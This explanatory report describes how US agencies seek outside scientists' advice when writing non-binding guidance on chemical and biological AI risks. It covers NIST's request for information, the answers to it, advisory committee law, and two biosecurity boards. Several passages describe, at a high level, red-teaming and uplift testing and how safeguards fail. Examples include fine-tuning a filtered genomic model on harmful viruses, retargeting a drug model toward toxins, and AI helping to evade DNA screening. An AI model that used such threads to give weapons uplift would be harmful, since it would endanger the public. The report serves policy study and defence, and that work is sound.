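# How governments draw on scientists when writing guidance on chemical and biological AI risks

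## Who writes the guidance and why it needs outside scientists

Several governments publish guidance on how to test, release and safeguard AI systems that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. This guidance recommends practices to AI developers, laboratories or agencies but is not legally binding. Chemists, biologists and AI researchers outside the offices that write it have much of the knowledge it needs. Officials have sought that knowledge through open calls for comment, standing advisory boards, commissioned studies, hiring and paid panels.

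In the United States, the main author of this guidance is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, through an AI institute that has changed its name twice since 2023. In Britain it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and in the European Union it is the European Commission. A detailed American example is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft with a sixteen-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse. (A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks.) The draft uses mild wording, mostly saying that developers "can" run a given test or "consider" a given safeguard.

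Even mild guidance matters because little federal law backs it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no single US law governs biosafety and biosecurity, and few enforceable penalties exist outside a programme that covers certain listed agents and toxins. Congress has passed no broad regulation of AI either. The White House issued two relevant policies in 2026. The July policy, on high-risk life-sciences research, does not apply to most purely computational work. The November policy requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. It places duties on those suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of AI models.

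### Chatbots, design tools and the weapons they might help with

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind a chatbot, answers questions in ordinary language. It can summarise papers, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Chem-bio AI models are more specialised. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defines them as models that help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples include protein design tools, viral vector design tools and autonomous experimental platforms. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up the US government's capacity to test AI models while at NIST, distinguishes the biological tools by their output, which is DNA and RNA sequences instead of text.

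The distinction determines which safeguards can work. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that genomic and protein models work on sequences and have no representation of what the user intends, so they cannot refuse in this way. Their developers rely instead on filtering the training data or restricting access, and both can fail. The makers of Evo 2, a genomic model, left out viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then trained it further on data from 110 harmful human viruses and restored a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Restricting access fails once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can then monitor or withdraw it. Chan and colleagues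 cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools that were assessed closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

NIST's 2025 draft focuses on foundation models and mostly leaves out specialised chemical and biological models, on the grounds that they usually need other methods of measurement. It is getting harder to treat the two separately, since language models can now operate the specialised tools for users.

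Guidance writers also have to account for differences between chemical and biological weapons. A chemical agent harms the people it reaches, so the toll depends on how much of it someone can make and spread, while a transmissible pathogen multiplies in its victims and can keep spreading long after its release. Chemical weapons require large quantities of raw materials, so it makes sense to monitor purchases. A biological agent can start from a tiny sample or synthetic DNA, and the obstacle is more often the skill to grow it. International inspectors check chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and biological controls rely on lists of dangerous agents and screening of DNA orders. NIST divides its threat scenarios by transmissibility, grouping chemical agents with biological ones that do not spread from person to person.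 It also notes that access to a model adds less danger when an attacker could already buy industrial chemicals from a legitimate supplier.

Both fields are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve beneficial and harmful ends. In the standard example, from chemistry, researchers took a generative model built for drug discovery and changed its objective from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. Within hours, they had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known agents. Nobody has a version of that model that can find medicines but can't be used this way.

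### What the authors have to decide

Guidance writers must decide which capabilities developers should test. The aim is to measure uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. NIST assesses this by asking who the attacker might be (such as a violent group with some funding or a lone scientist with a doctorate), what chain of tasks the attack requires, and which barriers a model could lower. These barriers can be technical, such as troubleshooting a failed culture, or operational, such as getting equipment past a supplier's checks. The attacker's belief that the project is too hard is also a barrier.

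The tests vary widely in cost and in what they prove. Written questions are cheap, and developers can run thousands of them. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only their usual resources, then compare what each achieves. The most informative uplift studies take place in a working laboratory, but researchers should not make a dangerous virus to test whether a model helps. NIST suggests using a harmless virus with similar technical characteristics. A virologist has to judge whether a given harmless virus is similar enough, and a wrong judgment could make the study falsely reassuring.

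NIST sorts capabilities by the balance of good and harm in their use and sets access accordingly. Help with reviewing literature might require a basic identity check, while help with laboratory troubleshooting might also require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with evading DNA screening warrants tight restriction. But NIST doesn't specify what test score should trigger these safeguards, and leaves developers to reach risk levels "acceptable to the organization".

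Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that officials should agree on the triggers for treating a risk as an emergency before they need them. In 2023 H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because his team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases. He finds no such agreement in AI, where the companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in autumn 2026 largely judge for themselves when a risk has become serious. One trigger he proposes is evidence that a person without advanced biological training used AI to get past experimental problems that previously needed expert judgement.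 This seems sensible, though it takes an experimentalist to recognise such an event, and Panjabi gives no numerical threshold for it.

Guidance writers must also decide what developers may publish, because spreading true information can create risks, known as information hazards. For example, a test report that explains exactly where a model helped an attacker most is useful to attackers as well as other developers. NIST suggests that developers can usually share their general method, their broad categories of attacker and how they recruited and organised their expert panels. It advises caution over detailed scenarios, risk estimates for particular attacks, newly discovered routes to harm and anything about specific pathogens. Details that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so checking each sentence on its own is not enough. This caution also makes it harder for outside scientists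 to criticise a conclusion when the evidence for it is in a restricted annex.

### Why no single group knows enough

The evidence that Chan and colleagues reviewed in September 2026 indicates that AI helps with biological work on a computer but helps much less at the laboratory bench. AI agents beat the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading synthesis screening, but no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments. In chemistry, Scale AI, a data company working with NIST's AI institute, tested roughly 30 leading models on 600 dual-use questions. Typical accuracy was about 50% and the best was about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

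How worried to be about this depends on which result one trusts. In one study of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks that mimicked parts of the process for recovering a virus from its genetic material, although novices made modest gains on intermediate steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year old by late 2026. Its results are also less reassuring in light of a later analysis, which reported that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from commercially made DNA. Even with accurate guidance, a user would still be some way from producing a virus, largely for lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up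 by doing an experiment and seldom manage to write down.

An engineer can read a benchmark score, but saying what it would mean in a lab takes someone who has worked in one and seen cultures die for no obvious reason. Biologists, in turn, can miss problems that a machine-learning researcher would think to check for. Chan and colleagues warn, for example, that a model can solve some sequence-based benchmarks without any biological understanding, using crude statistical cues such as the length of a sequence or the mix of its letters. Machine-learning researchers also know how to raise a model's performance with better prompts and added software, and a test that skips that step will understate what a determined user could get from the model.

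Neither group knows who is actually trying to build such weapons, or with what money and training. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies hold that information, and some of it is classified. NIST likewise says in its draft that developers know about the models, while government knows about attackers and past incidents. It lists scarce expertise among the main obstacles to managing the risk. NIST considers specialists with a record in both science and security the most valuable, and there are probably few of them.

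NIST's staff still had much to learn in 2024, judging by the questions they put to the public. They asked which methods existed for assessing the dual-use capabilities of chem-bio models, whether a test designed for one type of model would work for another, and how respondents would bring experts into a risk assessment.

### American policy since 2023

The US work began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a class of powerful models partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It told the Department of Commerce to produce guidelines for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. It also ordered a Homeland Security report on AI and such weapons, a National Academies study of AI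 and biosecurity, and a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The US AI Safety Institute, set up at NIST in 2023, released a first draft of the guidelines in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after NIST had received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, its tasks still include voluntary guidelines and unclassified evaluations, with biosecurity and chemical weapons among the named concerns. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House kept that role, asking CAISI to evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks. It also called on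 federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders.

An executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, and a new White House task force was given 120 days to recommend policy on biosecurity and other matters. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The institute that scientists advised when they answered NIST's questions in late 2024 has therefore lost its founding order and its name, and may soon lose some of its leaders.

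### Five questions to ask of each arrangement

Governments have set up very different channels for scientific advice, and the same five questions help in comparing them.

1. Whose expertise does it reach? An open call may attract policy groups and companies while missing the bench scientist who knows why a protocol fails.
2. How independent is the advice? Advisers may depend on the government that appoints them or on the AI companies whose products they assess. In the United States the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules on balance and openness for many such groups.
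3. How fast does it come? The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how quickly careful evidence can fall behind the models on sale.
4. Do the advisers see confidential evidence? Without it they can comment on method but have to take the threat on trust.
5. Did the text change? Officials can collect a great deal of good advice and publish what they would have published anyway, and only a comparison of drafts, or a frank account from the people who wrote them, can settle whether they did.

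## Open calls for written comment in the United States

On 4 October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute invited anyone with relevant knowledge to comment on chem-bio AI models by 3 December. It used a request for information (RFI), a notice that lists questions and sets a deadline for answers, published in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. An agency does not have to respond to comments on an RFI, as it does to significant comments on a proposed binding rule. An RFI also carries few legal requirements. People who comment separately do not form an advisory committee under federal law, and a general request in the *Federal Register* does not need the clearance that the Paperwork Reduction Act requires for a survey.

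NIST accepted answers only through the government's comment website. It promised to post every relevant answer "without change or redaction", and so warned people to leave out confidential material. Respondents could skip questions or raise topics of their own. NIST said only that the answers "may inform" its approach to testing and safeguards.

NIST asked 23 questions, starting with testing. It then asked about safeguards at each stage of a model's life, including which datasets would be most dangerous if someone used them to train a released model further. NIST also asked what happens when models work together, for instance when a language model runs a specialised design tool, or when an automated laboratory makes a substance with no person involved. The remaining questions covered existing defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, and how universities, companies and governments should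 cooperate.

In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), NIST said it hoped to hear from "a broad range of experts", and at least five organisations answered. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university group with 25 years' experience in biosecurity, sent the 32-page *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024). The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (2024), or EBRC, a non-profit partnership of researchers in that field, sent a nine-page answer to which members of its security working group contributed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sent a shorter answer, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024). Batalis and Venkatram (2024) wrote *RFI Response* for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, sent *Comment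 on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024).

### What to test

Johns Hopkins made the most concrete proposal, which was for the government or an outside provider to turn tests that developers already use to measure model performance into a standard kit of safety tests, using ProteinGym, a public collection that includes 217 sets of laboratory measurements. Many biological models come from small academic teams, which have neither the money nor much reason to build their own safety tests. A test of a model's skill with viral proteins can also serve as a safety test. The developers of ESM3, a large protein model, had tried this by training one version without sequences resembling worrying viral proteins and another with them, then comparing how well each predicted the effects of mutations. Leaving out the viral data made the model worse on viral proteins but not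 much worse on others.

The ESM3 comparison also addresses a difficulty that Batalis and Venkatram raised. The same physics keeps research proteins and toxins stable, so any model that can improve one can improve the other. And a model that fails to design something harmful may just be a poor model. To interpret the failure, testers also have to measure how well the model performs on harmless tasks, as ESM3's developers did.

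Johns Hopkins and EBRC disagreed about uplift studies. EBRC wanted the government to prioritize them and to test models both with and without their safeguards. It argued that some developers will never adopt safeguards, and that officials who know how much a model helps without them can decide whether to put controls elsewhere, such as on equipment or reagents. Johns Hopkins thought that uplift trials were a poor fit for biological models on their own. In a chatbot trial the comparison group has the internet, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a protein design tool. Its main worry about these tools was that they could produce dangerous information that no expert has yet, whereas chatbots mostly spread what experts already know.

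The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Johns Hopkins also wanted to know how far language models help people use biological tools. EBRC listed a study of this question as urgent, and the Frontier Model Forum wanted one too. EBRC cited January 2024 research by RAND as a sign that language models did not yet help would-be attackers much, but said this should continue to be checked. The gains that novices made on computer-based tasks, described in the previous section, show why continued checking was wise.

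The respondents were also wary of red-teaming, to different degrees. EBRC considered it useful as long as testers withheld their results until developers had fixed the flaws, though it acknowledged that some flaws have no easy fix. Johns Hopkins generally advised against trying to get a biological model to produce a dangerous design, because a successful test would create the hazard it was meant to prevent. It preferred harmless stand-ins, such as testing whether a model can make a harmless microbe more transmissible. It also warned that other countries could mistake a U.S. government project of this kind for weapons research.

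The Forum would start earlier, by describing how a particular attacker might proceed and where that attacker would get stuck. Testers would then check whether a tool removes the obstacle. NIST takes much the same approach in its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, published the following month. But chatbot testers already used this method, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Forum influenced NIST.

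### Which dangers come first

Johns Hopkins ranked the dangers, and put pandemics at the top. Its reasons were that a spreading pathogen is hard to stop, and that people have less immunity, and fewer medicines, against new or long-extinct ones. It would first test whether a model makes it much easier to bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or survives only in laboratories, or to create a new variant that could start a pandemic. NIST had defined chem-bio models so broadly, in its view, that most of them could never do harm on this scale. (It also wanted NIST to strike the word "novel" from the definition, because nobody can easily prove that a model's output is new.)

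The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work with the scientific community to identify which capabilities would signal serious risk, and then to design tests around them. It did not rank pathogens. The threshold for a protein model might not suit a model that designs small molecules. EBRC saw a problem with this approach, since a precise description of a dangerous capability can itself be an information hazard.

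The Forum's list reflects the general-purpose systems its members build. The Forum wanted research on whether such a system could help someone hide a weapons project, or contained information on where laboratories store pathogens and how they guard them. It also raised the possibility, which none of the others described in quite the same way, that a general-purpose system could help an attacker steal or extract a specialised model that its owner had restricted.

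Chemistry received little attention. NIST had asked about both chemical and biological models, but Johns Hopkins confined its recommendations to biology, and most of the Forum's proposals concerned biological threats. The EBRC and Georgetown comments mentioned small molecules and toxicity data only in passing. None of these organisations represents chemists in particular, and an open call gives the agency no way to make up for the missing input from chemists.

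### Whether to share weights and data

The respondents disagreed most about openness. Johns Hopkins wanted government guidelines against openly publishing the code, data or weights of biological models that have dangerous capabilities, or that someone could easily modify to have them. Researchers with a legitimate need would get managed access, which could range from simple registration to close checks on identity and use. Johns Hopkins expected the vast majority of biological models to be unaffected.

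It proposed similar treatment for what it called highly sensitive biological data. The term would cover data about a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that someone could modify to cause one, if the data reveal something dangerous about it, such as how it spreads or evades immunity. The term would also cover data that could help someone get around DNA screening.

EBRC told NIST that access controls on publicly developed datasets were "likely not feasible". Biologists routinely share data across institutions and countries, and if one laboratory restricts a dataset, another can try to regenerate it. As a recent example from its own community, EBRC cited Google DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. The company at first offered the model only through a website with a limit of ten submissions a day. After academics protested that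 they could not review the work properly, it released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the weights.

Batalis and Venkatram were also reluctant to restrict data. Pathogen genomes help public-health agencies to track new variants, and drug developers use toxicity data to drop candidates with bad side effects. A model trained without data on a class of dangerous molecules may fail to avoid them. They accepted that officials could perhaps define a small, clearly risky subset of data, but they wanted NIST to work on common standards for biological databases instead.

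Johns Hopkins was discussing new data and data not yet made public, so EBRC's point about the culture of open science is weaker than it first seems. The point about replication still holds. A restriction in one country only delays access to the data, and the length of the delay depends on how hard the experiments are to repeat, which none of the respondents estimated. Johns Hopkins and EBRC did agree that experts could review a potentially dangerous model before a public funder pays for it, and so before either problem arises.

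The Forum did not answer any of the questions on safeguards, weights and data, explaining that it works on general-purpose AI. That describes its remit fairly, but it meant NIST received no collective view from the largest AI companies on the most contested part of its request.

### What became of the answers

NIST released the second draft of its misuse guidelines, NIST AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025, six weeks after the RFI closed. This draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, but the answers to the RFI may not have shaped the draft. When NIST announced it in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, it credited the comments it had received on the first draft and did not mention the RFI. Six weeks was also very little time to read the answers and turn them into sixteen pages of guidance.

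The RFI was about specialised models, which the second draft mostly leaves out. In March 2025 EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025) supported the draft but recommended further work with scientists on the risks of specialised chemical and biological design tools, which its members had discussed three months earlier. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) wanted more detail in the appendix and more emphasis on the danger of resurrecting extinct pathogens, which it had put near the top of its December answer. None of this shows that the RFI changed NIST's guidance. The answers may have helped the institute's staff in their own testing, but that would not be publicly visible.

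The comments on the first draft are easier to follow. NIST published that draft in July 2024 and named a novel biological weapon as one example of an emerging risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), submitted that September, lists requests that can be compared with the next draft, which came out four months later.

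| What Johns Hopkins requested | What NIST did in the second draft |
|---|---|
| Count large biological models as dual-use foundation models | Kept the executive order's definition and left smaller specialised models out |
| Add a section on biological models, or flag where the advice differs for them | Added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, mainly of general-purpose models |
| Put high-consequence biological risks first | Separated threats that spread from person to person from those that do not |
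| Cover accidents, or make clear that only deliberate misuse is in scope | Limited the scope to deliberate misuse and excluded accidents |
| Recommend harmless stand-ins when testing for dangerous abilities | Suggested a harmless virus with similar technical characteristics |

The overlap is considerable, but it doesn't prove that Johns Hopkins caused the changes. Dozens of other experts commented and may have made the same requests, and virologists routinely use harmless stand-ins. NIST's official notice, reproduced in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), lists changes based on public comment "as well as two new appendices". That wording leaves open whether the comments influenced the appendices.

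Other commenters claimed some success. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Organisations like to report that officials listened to them, but these claims fit NIST's own account, which says it added material on open models and on companies other than the original developer. The comments probably changed the draft as a whole, but it is much less clear how much they changed the parts on chemistry and biology.

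President Trump's revocation of the executive order did not by itself end the guidelines, because they were also based on a statute, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March. As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, listed no later event for the guidelines.

### The Homeland Security report

The Department of Homeland Security had worked on the same problem earlier in 2024 without an open call. To write the report to the president required by Executive Order 14110, it had to consult experts from the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, universities and independent testing organisations. It finished the report in April. The recommendations concerned oversight of training data and of how developers train, release and use models. Safety tests and guardrails were the main tools proposed.

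Officials who choose their own experts can seek out a missing specialism and hear things in private that nobody would post on a public website, but outsiders cannot easily compare the advice with the result. NIST's RFI came out about five months after the report and covered much of the same ground without citing it. The order that had commissioned the report was then no longer in force. Although the department had chosen its experts, its recommendations had no more visible effect on NIST's guidance than the RFI did.

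### Whether open calls are worth it

An open call takes few agency resources and allows comments from people officials would not have thought to invite. It also leaves a record, which is needed for comparisons like the one in the table above.

Answering an open call takes more work than issuing one. The Johns Hopkins response to the RFI has more than 90 footnotes. The same centre answered NIST three other times between June 2024 and March 2025, starting with a comment on a draft about generative AI (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024), and it also wrote to the Department of Energy. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, mentioned in their comment on the first draft that they had already answered two NIST consultations that year. Organisations can keep this up if writing to governments is part of their job, but a postdoctoral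 researcher who trains protein models gets no pay and little credit for it.

A comment need not run to 32 pages, and a single paragraph from the right virologist could be more useful to NIST than a submission of that length. Scientific societies can also share out the work, as EBRC did, though its submission was uneven. Its account of the AlphaFold 3 dispute is the kind of thing officials need to hear from scientists, but elsewhere it recommends general machine-learning software that any developer would already know. The written form is only part of the problem. NIST's institute ran a consortium of outside organisations with a task force on chemical and biological misuse, and Johns Hopkins reported that the developers of biological models had largely been absent from that too. It advised the institute to actively recruit them.

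A harder problem is that the comments are public. A careful scientist will not post an information hazard on a government website, even if it is the most useful thing NIST could learn. The Forum referred to uplift studies in its answer but gave no results. However, NIST mostly asked about methods, which people can discuss more safely, and officials can at least learn from a public answer whom to contact. Johns Hopkins suggested going further by giving some outside experts secure access to the full details of risk assessments, and by holding a regular forum that might include classified briefings for company staff with security clearance.

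Another limitation is that the RFI included no step at which commenters had to answer each other. Johns Hopkins and EBRC gave NIST conflicting advice on uplift studies on the same day, and a short meeting might have shown them how close their positions were. The commenters seem to have wanted more exchange themselves. Johns Hopkins asked for its forum, EBRC asked for workshops and periodic meetings of chemists, biologists and AI researchers, and the Forum offered to bring experts together.

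Commenting on a draft worked better than answering the RFI, though the exchange was slow. Commenters on NIST AI 800-1 could object to a particular definition or a missing section and see four months later what NIST had done about it. RFI respondents had no text to correct, and NIST did not later send them one that it said built on their answers.

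## Standing US advisory boards and the question of pay

Members of a standing board can question one another and agree on joint advice, unlike people who respond separately to an open call. In the United States, such a board normally comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law on how federal agencies take advice from groups of outsiders. The General Services Administration (GSA) writes the rules for running these committees, and its *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes* puts their number at about 1,000. Two of them advise on biological threats. Officials have asked one of the two to study AI models in biology, but it has not yet published a report on them.

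### When a group of advisers becomes a committee

A group's name does not affect its legal status. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, include task forces, panels, working groups and councils among the bodies that count as advisory committees. The law applies to a group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is from outside the permanent federal workforce. Committees of the National Academies are exempt and work under separate rules.

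An agency can also stay outside the act by asking experts for their individual views, even in a group meeting. For example, a NIST official could ask each of ten virologists at a meeting whether a particular harmless virus is a fair substitute for a dangerous one in a laboratory test. If the official sought a joint answer, the group would start to look like a committee. Individual consultation is quick and private, and may be all an agency needs for a narrow technical question. But when the experts disagree, the official alone decides whom to believe, and outsiders have little chance of finding out what anyone said.

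An agency that wants joint advice has to write a charter setting out the committee's purpose, expected costs and number of meetings, and file it with Congress before the committee meets. Charters normally expire after two years unless the agency renews them, and the renewal paperwork can be detailed. The National Institutes of Health's *Office of the Director, Notice of Charter Renewal* (2026), for a council that reviews the agency's grant applications, covers staff time, payments to members, travel, the criteria for choosing members and why the council serves the public interest.

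The act also requires a fair balance of viewpoints for the committee's work, but it doesn't define balance for particular fields. A committee on chem-bio AI models would presumably need both chemists and biologists, and both people who release their models openly and people who want to restrict them. The agency selects the members, and its choice usually stands unless someone challenges it in court.

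A federal employee, the designated federal officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, attends, and can adjourn the meeting. Members therefore can't take up an urgent problem on their own, and a board can become inactive because nobody in the agency calls a meeting.

The public can normally attend committee meetings. Officials may close all or part of a meeting on grounds listed in the Government in the Sunshine Act, which include classified information and companies' trade secrets. A committee on AI and weapons could use these grounds to hear an intelligence briefing or a developer's confidential test results. However, the list doesn't cover information simply because sharing it would be dangerous. If a university team presented an unclassified result showing exactly where a model helps an attacker, officials would need another ground to close the meeting. Subcommittees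 can do preparatory work in private, but the full committee has to discuss their findings before any advice reaches the agency.

### Special government employees

Scientists who join a committee as individual experts usually become special government employees, a legal category for people the government takes on, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. This status matters mainly because it brings them under federal ethics law.

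New members report their investments, jobs and other sources of income, normally on a confidential form, and ethics officials check for conflicts of interest. It is a crime for a federal employee, including a special government employee, to work on a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or employer. For advisory committee members, the appointing official can waive the ban by certifying in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict.

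A standing exemption also covers general matters, such as advice that affects a whole industry, if the conflict comes only from the member's regular job. It would let a scientist at a protein-design company discuss guidance for all developers, but not a decision about her employer's model. The exemption does not cover shares in the company, which many AI researchers in industry own. Some of the people who know the most about frontier models would therefore need a waiver or have to sell their shares.

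Agencies do not have to pay committee members. Under the rules as of January 2025, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, an agency with authority to set pay may pay by the hour or the day, up to the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior federal appointees. That rate was $195,200 a year in 2025, or about $750 per working day. The agency head must personally approve any rate above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and members cannot receive bonuses. Agencies can reimburse travel whether or not they pay members, and can accept unpaid service from people who agree to it in writing beforehand. GSA has since cut the parts of its regulation that no statute requires and moved some of that material into guidance documents, so the details may have changed.

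### Two biosecurity boards

The National Biodefense Science Board advises the Department of Health and Human Services on biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical threats, and chemistry received little attention in the answers to NIST's open call. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. signed the board's current charter on 14 August 2026. According to the *National Biodefense Science Board Charter*, published by the department's preparedness agency, ASPR, four of the 13 voting members come from the drug, biotechnology and device industries and four from universities. Four more seats go to a practising health professional, someone from a health consumers' organisation, a specialist in children's health and a state, tribal or local health official, and the last has no set background. An AI researcher could in principle take a university or industry seat, but the charter doesn't mention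 AI.

ASPR took applications from 22 October to 22 November 2026 for unpaid appointments as special government employees. Members commit to three years and at least two public meetings a year, one of them in person in the Washington area, plus some online administrative meetings. They must also disclose their finances. Applicants send a cover letter, a CV and one letter of recommendation.

The board's members were unpaid, probably by the department's choice. The board's statute, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, refers to the days members spend on the board's work, in wording Congress normally uses to authorise daily pay.

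The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) has a narrower subject, the safety and security of biomedical research. Its charter, posted on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, budgets for members' compensation but sets no daily rate. The combined budget for pay and travel is just under $5,900 a year per member if all 25 seats are full.

| | National Biodefense Science Board | NSABB |
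|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biosafety and biosecurity of biomedical research |
| Voting seats | 13 | Up to 25, with five names listed in September 2026 |
| Term | Three years | Up to four years |
| Members' pay | None | In the budget, but with no stated rate |
| Estimated annual cost | $203,078, including staff | $147,127, plus $43,539 for staff |
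| Planned meetings | At least two a year | About three a year |
| Charter filed | August 2026 | April 2024, for two years |

The five members on NIH's list are a university research director who chairs the board, a safety manager at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a biomedical engineer, an infectious-disease preparedness specialist and a retired immunologist. None has a job title in AI. The list has been at least partly updated under the current administration, because it names Jeffery Taubenberger as acting head of the government's infectious-disease institute, a post he took up in 2025.

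Even so, the board may not be able to meet lawfully, because its charter may not have been renewed. *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) records that NIH renewed the charter on 7 April 2018, and the current one dates from 7 April 2024. Another renewal was due in April 2026, but in September NIH still displayed the 2024 version. A statute requires the board to exist, but it still needs a renewed charter to meet.

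The last meeting NIH lists for this board was on 21 November 2024. The board has had long gaps before, with no meetings listed between May 2017 and January 2020. NIH lists 28 meetings in the 19 years from June 2005, about half the rate anticipated in the board's current charter. Officials have tended to convene it only when they had a controversy to settle.

### The NSABB's assignment on AI

The NSABB received a thorough assignment on AI, apparently in late 2024, since the assignment cites the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines, which NIST replaced in January 2025. Officials asked the board how to identify and reduce the risks of in silico research (research done entirely on computers) and the models and datasets that go with it. They were most concerned about work that could directly enable someone to design a pathogen with pandemic potential, or a new agent or toxin.

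The board was to consider how to test whether a model helps with dual-use tasks and when to verify its users' identities. It was also to advise on how researchers should share results and datasets, and how they could apply NIST's guidelines when releasing a model. Nearly all of this concerned the specialised models that NIST's second draft mostly left out. Good advice could have filled that gap, and scientists with laboratory experience would have debated the advice among themselves first.

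NIH still lists the assignment as current work, but the board has not produced a report on it. The board's latest report, from March 2023, concerns oversight of laboratory research. The assignment was also tied to a 2024 policy on dual-use research that the government has since replaced.

Some of the work that the NSABB did finish has lasted. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza and coronaviruses and asked the board for advice. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait. According to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" in 2016 for the small share of this work that might need extra oversight. Congress and the press still use the term.

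### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The replacement policy came out on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for gain-of-function work that it classes as dangerous and for some research abroad. It credits no advisory board. The NSABB did not debate the policy at any listed meeting, since the last one was about six months before the May 2025 executive order that called for the policy. Officials may have consulted individual scientists, which would leave no public record.

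The policy still contains older advice from the NSABB. It defines dangerous research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or bringing back an extinct one. These are almost word for word the seven in the government's 2012 policy on dual-use research, which drew on a framework the NSABB proposed in 2007. A board can therefore influence policy after its members have left, and a count of recent meetings would miss that influence.

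The policy covers AI only when a computer design enters a laboratory, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. Without such a link, it does not prohibit a team from using a model to design a more transmissible virus, or from training such a model and publishing the weights. If the team seeks federal money to make the virus, the policy applies, and the government would refuse to fund the work if it met the definition of dangerous research.

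For everything else to do with AI, the policy directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene an interagency group that will "monitor advancements" where AI and biology overlap. The policy gives this group no power to approve or stop anything, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) called it an oversight body. If only permanent federal employees join, FACA will not apply to it either, so it will need no charter, public meetings or balance of viewpoints, and scientists outside government will learn of its conclusions only if officials publish them.

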